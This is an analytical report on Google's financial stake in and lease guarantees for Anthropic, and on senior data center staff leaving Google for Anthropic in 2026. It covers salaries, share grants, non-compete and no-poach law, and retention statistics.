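Alphabet's accounts suggest that it considers a default unlikely. In June 2026 it valued its liability at $815 million, about 2 percent of the maximum it could have had to pay at the time, $43.8 billion. That estimate depends on Alphabet's own assumptions about how likely a default is and how much it could recover.

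#### If Anthropic builds faster

Opening Anthropic's data centers sooner makes little difference to the $114.5 billion that Anthropic must spend with Google, because Anthropic owes that minimum regardless of its use. Google still benefits, because the TPUs in Anthropic's leased buildings cannot serve customers until those buildings open, and Anthropic would have less reason to order more if it had empty halls and chips in storage. Google's share of the $161.2 billion that Anthropic will pay for chips leased through Broadcom does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Google would earn from a faster opening.

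Faster building should also raise Anthropic's sales, which would increase Google's fees and the value of its stake in Anthropic. A 1 percent rise in Anthropic's share price from its first-day close would be worth about $1.7 billion to Google. One data center manager is unlikely to move the share price that much, but repeated delays in opening data centers could.

#### If Anthropic defaults

After a default, Google would owe rent on the guaranteed buildings and lose one of its largest cloud customers. Its shares in Anthropic might be worth very little, and many TPUs would need a new user.

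Google has more to lose as a shareholder than as a guarantor. At the first-day close, its stake in Anthropic was worth about $175 billion, while its guarantees and similar promises to all partners combined came to $98.5 billion. However, Google would have to pay any rent it owed under the guarantees in cash.

Google could also recover some of that rent. If it had to take over the whole Kentucky lease and sublet the buildings for 30 percent less than Anthropic had agreed to pay, it would lose about $285 million a year. It might also want the space for itself. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing capacity from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all, so it was short of capacity in 2026.

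This protection would be weakest in a general slump in demand for AI. Anthropic would be most likely to default then, and Google would have less use for the halls and difficulty finding new tenants. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argued that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

However, a default in the next few years looks unlikely. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September 2026, and then raised $81.3 billion in its share offering. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million was small by comparison. Alphabet could also afford to pay, with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, although $75.2 billion of that was SpaceX stock that it could not sell freely.

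#### If Anthropic needs Google's cloud less

This is more likely than a default and would hurt Google more slowly. Anthropic has to keep paying Google a minimum amount until July 2033, but it could spend anything above that elsewhere, so the main effect until then would be on growth.

Google would still earn money from TPUs in Anthropic's leased buildings, though probably less per gigawatt than when it also provides the building, power and staff. It would lose more if Anthropic switched to other chips. In July 2026 SiliconANGLE noted rumors that Anthropic might develop a chip with Samsung for serving customers. It also said it was unclear which chips would go into the Kentucky campus. Google may therefore have guaranteed a building that will hold a competitor's chips.

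### What competition authorities have said

Regulators have looked at the partnership because an investor that is also a supplier might gain control over a rival. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into investments and partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, including Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that such partnerships could affect other firms' access to computing power and engineering talent, make it harder for AI developers to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The report did not accuse Google or Anthropic of breaking the law.

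The FTC's main concern about talent was that large cloud companies and their partners would tie up skilled people whom other AI developers needed. The staff who left Google for Anthropic moved from a cloud company to a developer, but the two companies are partners, so the moves did not make these people available to anyone outside the partnership.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also reviewed the partnership. In November 2024 it decided it had no grounds for a merger investigation, because it did not believe Google had acquired material influence over Anthropic.

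The US Justice Department once wanted a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, as part of its case over Google's dominance in internet search. It had dropped that proposal by March 2025, Data Center Dynamics reported.

All these decisions came before the $40 billion investment plan, the lease guarantees and most of the known staff moves. Google still has no vote, so the British reasoning may hold. But influence can also come from contracts, and Anthropic now depends on Google for far more chips and financial support than it did in 2024. No authority seems to have published a finding on the current partnership.

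### Do the staff moves hurt Google or help it?

The simplest view is that Google is losing scarce people to a competitor. It lost Brett Rogers and John M. Wilson, who had both led data center construction, when it had more to build than ever before. Alphabet spent $132 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September it had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service, mostly data centers and servers, up from $78.6 billion in December. It had also signed $130.5 billion of leases that had not begun.

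Google's stake in Anthropic offsets only a small part of such a loss. A manager who brings a gigawatt online a week early saves the owner of the chips about $130 million, by the earlier estimate. If that happens at Anthropic, Google's 13.7 percent share of the benefit is about $18 million. Google would keep the whole amount if it happened at one of its own sites.

This comparison assumes that Google cannot replace the manager. If Google has a capable deputy ready and Anthropic has nobody, the move could do Google little harm and still speed up Anthropic's sites. This is plausible for some of the 12 people, because Google has many more experienced builders than Anthropic, but nobody outside Google knows who took over their work.

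The moves could also help Google. Several of these people know how Google designs buildings for TPUs, and Anthropic is putting TPUs in buildings whose rent Google has guaranteed. If they prevent a cooling fault or a late opening, they protect Google's chip sales. They also make Anthropic a safer tenant. That matters to Google because, according to 张, its executives consider the risk of default by the final user as well as by Fluidstack.

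This explanation fits some jobs better than others. Liwen Mao leads data center design at Anthropic and Adam Johnson leads electrical work, so both could plausibly help with the American TPU sites. But developers and Fluidstack do much of the work at those sites, and no report links either of them to a particular building.

Wilson's job fits this explanation poorly. All six guaranteed sites known by name are in the United States, while Wilson works on Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Anthropic's one publicly known site in that region, in Norway, will use Nvidia chips. Amir Salek's appointment may even work against Google, since any chip Salek's team develops could replace TPUs.

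The timing shows only that Google tolerated the moves. It backed the Lake Mariner leases in August 2025, before the first known hire, and its signed guarantees nearly tripled in the first nine months of 2026, while its staff were leaving. TeraWulf announced the Kentucky guarantee less than four weeks after the reports about Wilson. If the departures had seriously angered Google's leaders, they could have refused that guarantee or asked for harsher terms. Demanding a hiring ban in return would have been legally risky, because agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff can break US competition law.

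There is no public evidence that Google encouraged anyone to leave for Anthropic. A more ordinary explanation for the known facts is that Google's finance and cloud teams were selling chips to a large customer while individual employees were accepting better or more interesting jobs there.

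## What draws these people away, and what can Google do to keep them?

The people who moved have said little in public about their reasons. Udinmwen quoted John M. Wilson on the "stakes and scale" of the new job. In a LinkedIn announcement quoted by Construction Digital, Sana Ouji wrote of "taking on a new challenge" and called her view of the energy industry from inside Google "a true privilege".

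Such posts are weak evidence of why people leave. "A new challenge" could describe almost any change of job. Former bosses, new colleagues and possible future employers may all read a LinkedIn announcement, so the writer has good reason to leave out money, a missed promotion or a quarrel. Ouji's kind words about Google do not show whether she was content there.

The meaning of Wilson's phrase isn't obvious, because Google builds far more than Anthropic does. "Scale" may refer to how fast Anthropic is growing. "Stakes" may refer to AI itself, since Anthropic says in its job advertisements that its systems have "enormous social and ethical implications".

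### Salaries

Job advertisements allow a rough comparison of pay, because California and New York require most employers to publish salary ranges. Britain has no such rule, but Anthropic's *Transaction Principal*, a spring 2026 advertisement for a London-based job negotiating European leases, listed £225,000 to £270,000. A later copy, *Transaction Principal, EU*, gives the salary as £1, evidently a placeholder, so the range may have changed.

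The most similar job at the two companies is managing construction on site. Google's advertisement for a *Technical Program Manager, Data Center Construction* and Anthropic's for a senior capacity delivery manager share whole sentences. In both, the manager "develops and enhances the skillset" of the contractors, and nearly identical wording describes building on the "fastest possible schedule". Someone evidently adapted one advertisement from the other, or both from an older text. Anthropic had hired several managers from Google, so the wording may have come with them.

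| Employer | Job | Published salary | Minimum experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Senior capacity delivery manager, US | $365,000–$435,000 | 10 years |
| Anthropic | Data center security area lead, New York | $290,000–$365,000 | — |
| Anthropic | Lease negotiator, London | £225,000–£270,000 | 10 years |
| Google | Construction program manager, US | $192,000–$278,000 | 8 years |
| Google | Construction program manager, Georgia | $240,000–$333,000 | 10 years |
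| Google | Pre-construction manager, US | $221,000–$311,000 | 10 years |

At the middle of each range, Anthropic's senior delivery manager earns $400,000 and Google's construction manager $235,000, a difference of 70 percent. But Anthropic's job is more senior, and Google adds a bonus. Google's advertisement for a job with the same title in Appling, Georgia, listed a target bonus of 25 percent. That would bring pay there to between $300,000 and $416,000 and reduce Anthropic's lead at the middle of the range to about 12 percent. Anthropic's job is also based in San Francisco or New York, where employers usually pay more than in rural Georgia.

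The closest Google job to the London one, though not an exact match, is *Pre-Construction Manager, Data Center Delivery and Engineering*, from late 2025, which involves negotiating contracts with builders. At $1.30 to the pound, Anthropic's London salary would be about $293,000 to $351,000, somewhat above Google's American range before any bonus. British salaries for this work tend to be lower than American ones, so Anthropic seems to be paying well for London.

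Anthropic appears to offer higher salaries, but the difference is probably too small to explain why a senior manager would leave Google after 17 or 20 years. These advertisements are all for jobs below Wilson's level, and shares usually make up more of the pay in senior jobs like Wilson's.

### Shares

Both companies pay partly in shares, and the effect of those shares depends on when an employee receives them. Employers commonly grant restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later, or stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed exercise price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant. Both normally vest over several years, so employees earn them gradually and lose whatever hasn't vested if they leave early.

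Suppose a manager joins a private company whose shares are worth $50 each and receives 40,000 restricted stock units, worth $2 million, that vest evenly over four years. The table compares the value of the full grant with that of the same number of options at different share prices. The last row is for a colleague who joined years earlier, when the shares were worth $1.

| Grant of 40,000 | Shares at $25 | Shares at $50 | Shares at $75 |
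|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted stock units | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Options with a $50 exercise price | Nothing | Nothing | $1 million |
| Options with a $1 exercise price | $960,000 | $1.96 million | $2.96 million |

A stock market listing lets employees sell their shares, at a price that changes every day instead of one negotiated with a few investors. It does not by itself make the shares more valuable. People who joined shortly before the listing gain if the new price is higher, but they have taken a pay cut if it is lower, and any options they hold may then be worthless.

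Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in mid-2026. Love and colleagues noted in June that joining before the listing offered even well-paid staff at large companies a rare payday. The company went public in November at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the first day's close of $97.17, it was worth about $1.75 trillion including shares that employees and others could still receive, or $1.27 trillion without them, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

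Employees gained less than the rise in Anthropic's value from $965 billion to $1.75 trillion suggests, because the company also sold new shares. The $1.75 trillion value implies about 18 billion shares, of which roughly 1.3 billion were new, so each share was worth about $58 in mid-2026 and gained about two thirds by the first close. A manager who received $2 million of stock at the mid-2026 price would have had about $3.4 million on paper, most of it not yet vested.

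That gain is large, but much smaller than the headline figures. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) put the average employee's holding at nearly $44 million. It valued 1.77 billion options and more than 1 billion restricted stock units at $83 each, then divided the total by about 5,300 employees. Former employees hold some of those awards, and early employees hold far more than recent ones.

The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report, shows how much employees' gains depend on when they joined. Options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, compared with $2.91 for those outstanding at the end of September 2026. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four fifths of its current staff joined after that. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private companies' shares, told Reuters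 that very junior early employees should do better than someone very senior who joined just before the listing.

The known data center hires from Google all joined within about a year of the listing, so they are in the late group. Those who joined before the mid-2026 fundraising, such as Peter Sarossy and Winnie Leung, probably received their shares at a lower price than Wilson did.

Anthropic's staff also have to wait for much of the money. Employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell up to another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further dates, extending beyond the results for the second quarter of 2027. A manager who joined in autumn 2026 may not have been able to sell anything at first, because at many companies no stock vests during the first year.

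After those first two opportunities, most employees will have to schedule their sales in advance. They must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in a written plan, and many will then have to wait 60 days, twice the legal minimum, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading. Other large technology companies typically just ban sales during certain periods, so the rule makes Anthropic shares less convenient to own than Google's.

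Google's shares could not offer the same prospect of a large gain as Anthropic's. Google was already worth more than $4 trillion in June 2026, so it would have had to add that much again to double in value, while Anthropic needed to add less than $1 trillion. Business Insider considered this a simpler explanation for why Google's researchers left than unhappiness with its strategy, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The argument should apply to data center managers too, though their share grants are probably smaller.

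But the prospect of a listing would have tempted people at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta just as much, so it does not explain why so many of the named hires came from Google. Experience with TPUs is a more likely reason, along with the tendency to hire former colleagues. Once Leung was in charge of data center infrastructure at Anthropic, people who had worked with Leung at Google could easily have asked about jobs there.

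If the listing was the main attraction, fewer people should leave Google now, because new hires receive shares in a public company at the market price. No new hires have been named since October 9, which fits this explanation. But two months is a short time, and a manager who accepted an offer in November might not start until the new year.

### The work itself

The two companies advertise the same kind of work under very different conditions. Anthropic tells candidates for the senior delivery job that they will "often be on an island" and will have to earn influence on site, because nobody will be there to give them authority. It wants people who can think about a data center the way children think about a tree fort or a Lego set, as something simple that they can work out for themselves.

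Google describes a job that involves more people. Its program manager in Georgia must balance the wishes of several partner teams, keep to the schedule and budget, and solve problems within a "matrix organization", in which employees report to more than one manager. The other construction advertisement lists several internal groups by their initials alone. A manager at Google can call on more specialists, but more people can object to a decision.

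The contrast is partly a matter of recruiting style, since Google also asks for people who cope well with ambiguity and need little supervision. But Anthropic is newer to this work. In November 2026, after the stock market listing, its job advertisement *Area Lead, Data Center Security Operations (NORAM)* (2026) described a function "still in build mode".

A move to Anthropic can also mean managing fewer people. Anthropic's security lead has no direct reports and its senior delivery manager has no large team, whereas Google's construction job requires five years of experience managing people. The change might seem like a step down to people who judge their careers by the size of their department, but a relief to those tired of meetings.

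New work may have appealed especially to people with long careers at Google, such as Leung, Sarossy and Zach Miller. They had probably already earned a lot from Google's shares, so another large grant would matter less to them and a risky job would be easier to accept. This is a guess based on their years of service, and it applies less to people with shorter careers there, such as Brett Rogers.

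### Disputes over computing power

Some of the AI researchers who left Google in 2026 had a more specific complaint about computing power. Noam Shazeer, the Gemini co-leader who went to OpenAI, had told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's computing power in favor of another project, according to an October report in Mint. Love and colleagues wrote that the division of computing power had also led other employees to leave. Their sources said Google made the change to bring teams closer together and simplify the early training of its models.

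Shazeer's case also shows that money can't guarantee someone will stay. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought him back from his startup, Character.AI, and he stayed less than two years. Part of that sum was for a license to the startup's technology, but few employers could spend more to secure one person.

The causes of the other departures that summer are less clear. John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who were all going to Anthropic, had worked together on predicting protein structures, and one leaving may have made it easier for the others to leave. Arthur Conmy, a research engineer, said he was joining Anthropic to work on AI safety. None of the four is known to have left because of computing power.

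There is no evidence in the reports that such disputes led infrastructure staff to leave. A researcher whose project loses its chips may be unable to continue it, but a data center manager doesn't depend on chips in that way, and a shortage makes the manager's work more valuable to the company. A comparable grievance for a builder would be a canceled site or a refused budget, but Google was expanding its construction at record speed.

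### What the law allows

Google has few legal means of stopping these moves. A non-compete is a contract term that bars departing staff from working for a rival for a set time. California, where both companies have their headquarters, has voided nearly all such terms since the 19th century. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code makes exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restrictions.

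A law that took effect in 2024 goes further and makes these terms unenforceable in California wherever and whenever the employee signed them. Courts in other states may not accept that. Google has data center staff in states such as Georgia, where courts can enforce a reasonable non-compete against some managers and professionals. It is unclear whether Google's contracts there include such terms.

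British courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer, such as confidential information, and lasts no longer than reasonably necessary. AI researchers in Britain, where Google DeepMind's leadership is based, often have long non-competes. Love and colleagues reported that Jumper would therefore probably not start at Anthropic until 2027.

A similar delay could matter for data center work in Europe. If a manager in London had to wait a year, Anthropic would have to choose sites and agree on designs without that person. Wilson's new job covers the region, but the reports do not say where Wilson worked for Google or under which country's law. A non-compete only delays a move to a competitor, and the employer may have to pay the person not to work in the meantime.

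#### Agreements not to hire

Google would take a legal risk if it asked Anthropic to stop recruiting its staff. US competition law treats a no-poach agreement, in which employers promise not to hire or approach each other's employees, much like an agreement to fix prices. A no-poach agreement holds down pay because workers receive fewer offers.

In September 2010 Google, Apple, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar settled a case with the US Justice Department, which had accused Google of making agreements with Apple, Intel and Intuit that barred cold calls to employees. The companies did not admit wrongdoing but accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. Google, Apple, Adobe and Intel later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

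The 2010 settlement allowed limits on recruiting that were reasonably necessary to a genuine collaboration, such as a joint project. Google and Anthropic collaborate on chips and data centers, so a narrow promise not to recruit the engineers on one shared project might be lawful. A general ban on hiring Google's data center and infrastructure staff would be much harder to defend. Staff have kept moving to Anthropic, which suggests that if the companies have any such agreement, it does not cover these people.

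#### Trade secrets

Departing employees may take their skills and general experience to a competitor, but not their employer's trade secrets. Google's data center secrets could include detailed cooling designs, the prices it has negotiated with suppliers, or a list of sites it hopes to buy. Experience and secrets can be hard to separate, because a person who has spent years on a design will remember parts of it even without copying any files.

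California courts generally will not block someone from taking a job merely because they know secrets and might use them. Google would need evidence that the person had taken or disclosed confidential information, or was about to.

The criminal case against Linwei Ding shows what strong evidence of trade secret theft looks like. According to the Justice Department, Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about its AI infrastructure to a personal account. The files covered the design of TPU and GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors said Ding pasted the material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

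Ding's conduct was very different from openly accepting a job at a competitor. Neither Construction Digital nor Love and colleagues mention a legal claim over the moves to Anthropic that they reported. A claim may still exist, because their articles date from June or earlier and companies often handle such disputes through private letters. Google would also have to weigh the downsides of suing a large customer in which it owns shares.

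### Google's reply

Google's public response has been about researchers. Demis Hassabis, who spoke at an event in Cannes about winning a "fair share" of talent, also said Google had by far the largest and broadest group of researchers of any AI lab. He called the competition the fiercest the technology industry had ever seen. When Love and colleagues asked about the departures, a Google spokesperson pointed to these remarks and said the company was confident in its position.

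The size of a research group does not indicate whether Google has enough people to design substations. The reply did not mention data center staff or any new measures to keep employees. Google does not seem to have announced any such measures for its data center staff, but companies rarely publicize them, and Google may well have made private offers.

Apple's experience suggests that bonuses would have to be large. *Apple Hands Out Rare Bonuses To iPhone Designers* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in March 2026, after OpenAI had hired dozens of its engineers, Apple gave many of its iPhone designers stock worth $200,000 to $400,000, vesting over four years. That is $50,000 to $100,000 a year, while OpenAI and others were offering some engineers about $1 million a year in stock. Apple had also tried bonuses of $180,000 in 2021, largely without success.

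Google could afford to pay a small group more. Paying 50 senior data center managers an extra $1 million each would cost $50 million a year. By the earlier estimate, an idle gigawatt of chips loses $19 million of value a day, so the payments would be worthwhile if they prevented three days of delay at one such site each year. But Google would also be paying people who never meant to leave, and colleagues outside the group would soon ask for the same.

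Changing the work might keep some people whom higher pay would not. Google could give a manager full responsibility for a campus, with fewer internal groups to consult, which is close to what Anthropic advertises. This is harder for Google because it builds many sites at once and saves money by making them alike, and managers who work independently may depart from the standard design.

Google can also try to hire people back, as it did with Shazeer. For now, it would have to replace the unvested Anthropic shares they would give up by leaving. That will cost less as the shares vest, or if their price falls. According to The National, the research firm PitchBook valued Anthropic at $79 a share, well below the first day's close, and expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast as more employees and early investors become free to sell.

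## How much does Google lose, and how much does Anthropic gain?

Anthropic probably gains more from these moves than Google loses, because Google has many other people who know how to build data centers and Anthropic had very few. Nothing the two companies have published shows either effect yet.

By headcount, Google's loss is tiny. Alphabet (2025) reported 190,167 employees at the end of September 2025, almost 9,000 more than a year earlier. The 12 known recruits would be about one in 16,000. It would be better to compare them with Google's data center staff alone, but the company does not seem to publish that number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 5,000 such staff, of whom 100 could run a very large building program. Losing 12 of the 5,000 would hardly matter in itself, but it would be a serious problem if half a dozen of them were among the 100. Outsiders have no way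 to find out the real numbers.

Alphabet's capital spending has not slowed either. It reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the roughly $24 billion of a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. After the reports about John M. Wilson, Alphabet kept its full-year forecast of $195 billion to $205 billion, and its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, still expected a significant increase in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so the forecast leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter.

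A dozen people can still matter if they held rare posts. Wilson was Google's global design and construction chief, according to Udinmwen, a post that usually only one person at a company holds. Journalists have reported the length of service for seven of the 12, who had spent at least 85 years at Google in total. A vacancy in one of these posts can also delay the people who do the next stage of the work.

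Google could probably fill some of the other jobs on the list more easily. Liwen Mao was a staff data center system architect, and large technology companies usually have many engineers at the senior grade of "staff". Scarlett Chen worked on advanced technology and innovation, which may matter more to Google's later designs than to the sites it is building now.

Not all of this experience came from Google. Wilson spent six years there, working on undersea infrastructure as well as data centers. Before that he led design and construction in Europe for Amazon, and earlier he was a chief of staff in the British Army and an infrastructure director at NATO. He was already an experienced builder when Google hired him, and Google can hire others like him.

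### Google's own hires

Google had already hired a senior data center executive from outside the company by the spring of 2026. Gareth Johnston, previously chief delivery officer at Stack Infrastructure, became its vice president of global data center delivery and engineering, according to *People Moves* (2026) in Data Centre Magazine's April issue. He oversees the building of data centers for AI and cloud services worldwide, including gigawatt sites.

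Johnston's arrival became public about two months after news that Brett Rogers, who had led construction at Google, was at Anthropic. Johnston may have taken over some of Rogers's work, though no report connects the two. Johnston's job also overlaps with Wilson's, and it is unclear whether Wilson reported to him. Udinmwen named no successor to Wilson, and Google does not seem to have announced one. Since Johnston is in charge of delivery worldwide, Google may have divided Wilson's work among existing staff.

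Stack may have lost more than Google did in what the press described as a contest between Anthropic and Google. It is a much smaller company than Google, and it lost two of its top executives within a few months. Tim Hughes, its chief development officer, joined Anthropic in February 2026, and its chief delivery officer joined Google by April.

Google also lost its head of data center energy in EMEA, Maud Texier, to the British energy supplier Octopus Energy rather than to Anthropic, and Aris Karcanias took over the job in London, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Google Hires Aris Karcanias for EMEA Data Centre Power Role*. The appointment became public in June 2026, according to BeBeez's *Google appoints new head of data center energy & infrastructure in EMEA* (2026).

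Karcanias's hiring shows that Google can fill such a post quickly, but also that a replacement can differ from the person who left. He had held senior positions at two consulting firms and had spent twenty years building and backing energy companies. That experience should help him find and finance clean power, but he may have to learn how a hyperscaler plans its own sites. He joined an established division under Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of energy and power, and can learn from people who have done the work for years. Anthropic had no such division when Sana Ouji left Google's energy staff to join it in April.

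Google has also recruited from Amazon, its largest cloud competitor. The Information reported that Google Cloud earlier hired Vonderhaar, who had overseen Amazon's data centers worldwide and led its capacity planning. That hire and Wilson's earlier move from Amazon to Google suggest that senior data center builders have long moved among a few large employers. For most of that time Google was hiring these people, and in 2026 it began losing them as well.

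These hires do not offset the losses one for one. Google has publicly gained a global delivery chief and an energy head in 2026, against about a dozen named departures. But the press followed the departures more closely than the arrivals, and it rarely reports promotions inside Google.

### Do Google's losses stand out?

Public information suggests that OpenAI lost more of its data center leaders in 2026 than Google did. Peter Hoeschele, a key figure in OpenAI's Stargate data center project, went to Meta early in the year with two colleagues. Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, left in August. In October, Uday Ruddarraju replaced Sachin Katti as OpenAI's head of infrastructure and compute, according to Mint.

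| Employer | Who left the post | Destination | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | John M. Wilson, design and construction | Anthropic | — |
| Google | Maud Texier, EMEA energy | Octopus Energy | Aris Karcanias |
| OpenAI | Peter Hoeschele and two colleagues, Stargate | Meta | — |
| OpenAI | Chris Malone, head of data centers | — | Three people |
| OpenAI | Sachin Katti, head of infrastructure | Remains an adviser | Uday Ruddarraju |
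| Stack Infrastructure | Tim Hughes, development | Anthropic | — |
| Stack Infrastructure | Gareth Johnston, delivery | Google | — |

Malone left OpenAI after only 17 months. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* reports that OpenAI had split up his job before he left, with Ruddarraju leading the data center team, Brent Mayo running building and delivery, and Spas Lazarov leading engineering. Malone had also begun reporting to Katti instead of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI gave no reason for his exit. It was reviving plans to lease whole data centers, which may have left less work for someone who builds them.

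Two months later Katti was stepping down too. In about a year at OpenAI, he had overseen an 8 GW project in Ohio and a site in Georgia, the first that OpenAI designed and led itself. Ruddarraju, who had built a large part of xAI's Colossus computing cluster before joining OpenAI in 2025, expected a smooth handover because he already worked with the engineering and construction staff, and Katti's strategy and business teams were staying.

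OpenAI's experience is somewhat reassuring for Google because it shows that a company can lose the heads of its building program and keep announcing enormous sites, provided someone who already knows the work is ready to take over. But it is too early to tell whether OpenAI's sites will open on time, and three leadership changes within a year leave suppliers and contractors unsure whom to deal with. Hess (2026), in *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, saw Malone's exit as a sign that the industry has trouble keeping such people, even at companies that pay very well.

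Meta hired Hoeschele's group, but Sham Parmar and others who had worked on its data centers went to Anthropic.

Google's losses stand out only in the number of named people who went to the same employer, and that is partly a result of how journalists covered them. Trade reporters kept a running list of moves from Google to Anthropic but covered OpenAI's departures one executive at a time. A LinkedIn search for everyone who moved from Amazon or Microsoft to a younger AI company might produce a list just as long.

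Google has also lost executives in other fields to OpenAI. *OpenAI Hires Another Google Cloud Global Partner Executive* (Haranas, September 2026) lists Brian Kane, Colleen Kapase and Philip Larson among OpenAI's recruits. All three had managed Google Cloud's relations with the firms that sell and install its products. OpenAI had also hired the president of Wiz, the security company that Google bought for $32 billion. Fast-growing young AI companies need both sales managers and builders, and Google employs plenty of each. These other departures make the data center moves look less like a special weakness in Google's building program.

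### The 11-to-1 ratio

Articles about Google's staff often mention a much larger imbalance, taken from a May 2025 report on technology workers by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). The firm found that engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between OpenAI and Anthropic, the ratio was 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

SignalFire uses software that tracks more than 650 million people, and its retention figures come from public LinkedIn profiles, which may leave out dates or jobs. The firm did not publish the number of moves behind the ratio, so the ratio could be based on hundreds of engineers or a few dozen.

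The sizes of the two companies also matter. Suppose DeepMind had 3,000 engineers and Anthropic had 300, and each lost 1 percent of its engineers to the other in a year. Thirty people would go to Anthropic and three would go to DeepMind, a ratio of 10 to 1, even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch. SignalFire did not say whether it had adjusted for this, but it conceded that some of the imbalance was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable new company and DeepMind was a larger one with many long-serving staff.

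SignalFire's retention figures make the ratio less alarming. Among people hired at least two years earlier, 80 percent had stayed for two years at Anthropic and 78 percent at DeepMind, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. DeepMind kept its new staff almost as well as Anthropic did, even though most people who moved between the two companies went from DeepMind to Anthropic.

SignalFire does not seem to have updated the ratio since, but Zeki Data published an analysis with a related measure in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to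 Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

Zeki's numbers suggest that DeepMind's position weakened after SignalFire's report. But DeepMind was still growing, and three out of four people who left went somewhere other than Anthropic. The two measures also differ, since SignalFire compared moves in each direction between two companies, while Zeki compared all of DeepMind's arrivals with all of its departures.

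Neither firm measured data center staff. SignalFire compared AI labs that have their own company pages on LinkedIn, and someone who builds data centers for Google would normally be listed under Google, not DeepMind. Zeki counted 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies and left out managers and executives, so it would have excluded Wilson, Rogers and Winnie Leung even if they had worked at DeepMind. But SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), published three months after the report on AI labs, looked at Google as a whole and placed it among the five companies that set the standard for keeping top engineers.

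### Does performance move with the person?

Anthropic gains from an experienced manager only if that person can do as well there as at Google. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), the best-known research on this question, examined star security analysts on Wall Street, who advise investors on which shares and bonds to buy. Those who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years.

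An earlier article, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), followed 1,052 analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. It counted analysts as stars if they appeared in the annual rankings of *Institutional Investor*, a magazine that asks large investors which analysts have helped them most. Fewer than 5 percent of American analysts made the rankings in 1996.

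Analysts are unusually good subjects for such a test because most who change banks stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients. If their ranking then falls, the change of employer is a likely cause. In the year after a move, 46 percent did poorly, and performance fell by about 20 percent on average.

Performance fell most among analysts who moved alone or joined a bank with weaker resources. For those who moved between banks of similar strength, the decline lasted two years. Analysts who moved to a stronger bank, or who brought colleagues with them, had no significant decline. Groysberg and his coauthors concluded that much of what looked like personal talent had depended on the employer's staff, systems and reputation.

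Some of the decline might have happened even if the analysts had stayed, because a bank is most likely to approach an analyst after an exceptionally good year, and the next year is usually more ordinary. Analysts also chose whether to move and whom to take along, so those who persuaded a whole team to follow may have been better managers to begin with. The rankings are based on the opinions of clients, who may think less of an analyst simply because a smaller bank has fewer salespeople to call clients.

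The move from Google to Anthropic resembles the worst case in one way, since Anthropic has far fewer people, procedures and suppliers for building data centers. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. A manager who used to ask Google's specialists about a cooling pump may face similar delays now that they have to find an outside engineer.

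In another way the move resembles one of the study's best cases, because so many former colleagues went too. Analysts did better when they brought other analysts, salespeople and traders with them. Anthropic's recruits cover construction, electrical design, security, operations and energy, and Asad Malik, who leads its compute finance strategy, can work out how to pay for it all. But they arrived one by one over about a year, and no report describes how closely they had worked together at Google. Adam Johnson, apparently the first to arrive, would have found few former colleagues there, while Wilson found at least nine. Hoeschele's move to Meta with two colleagues is closer to what the researchers meant by a team.

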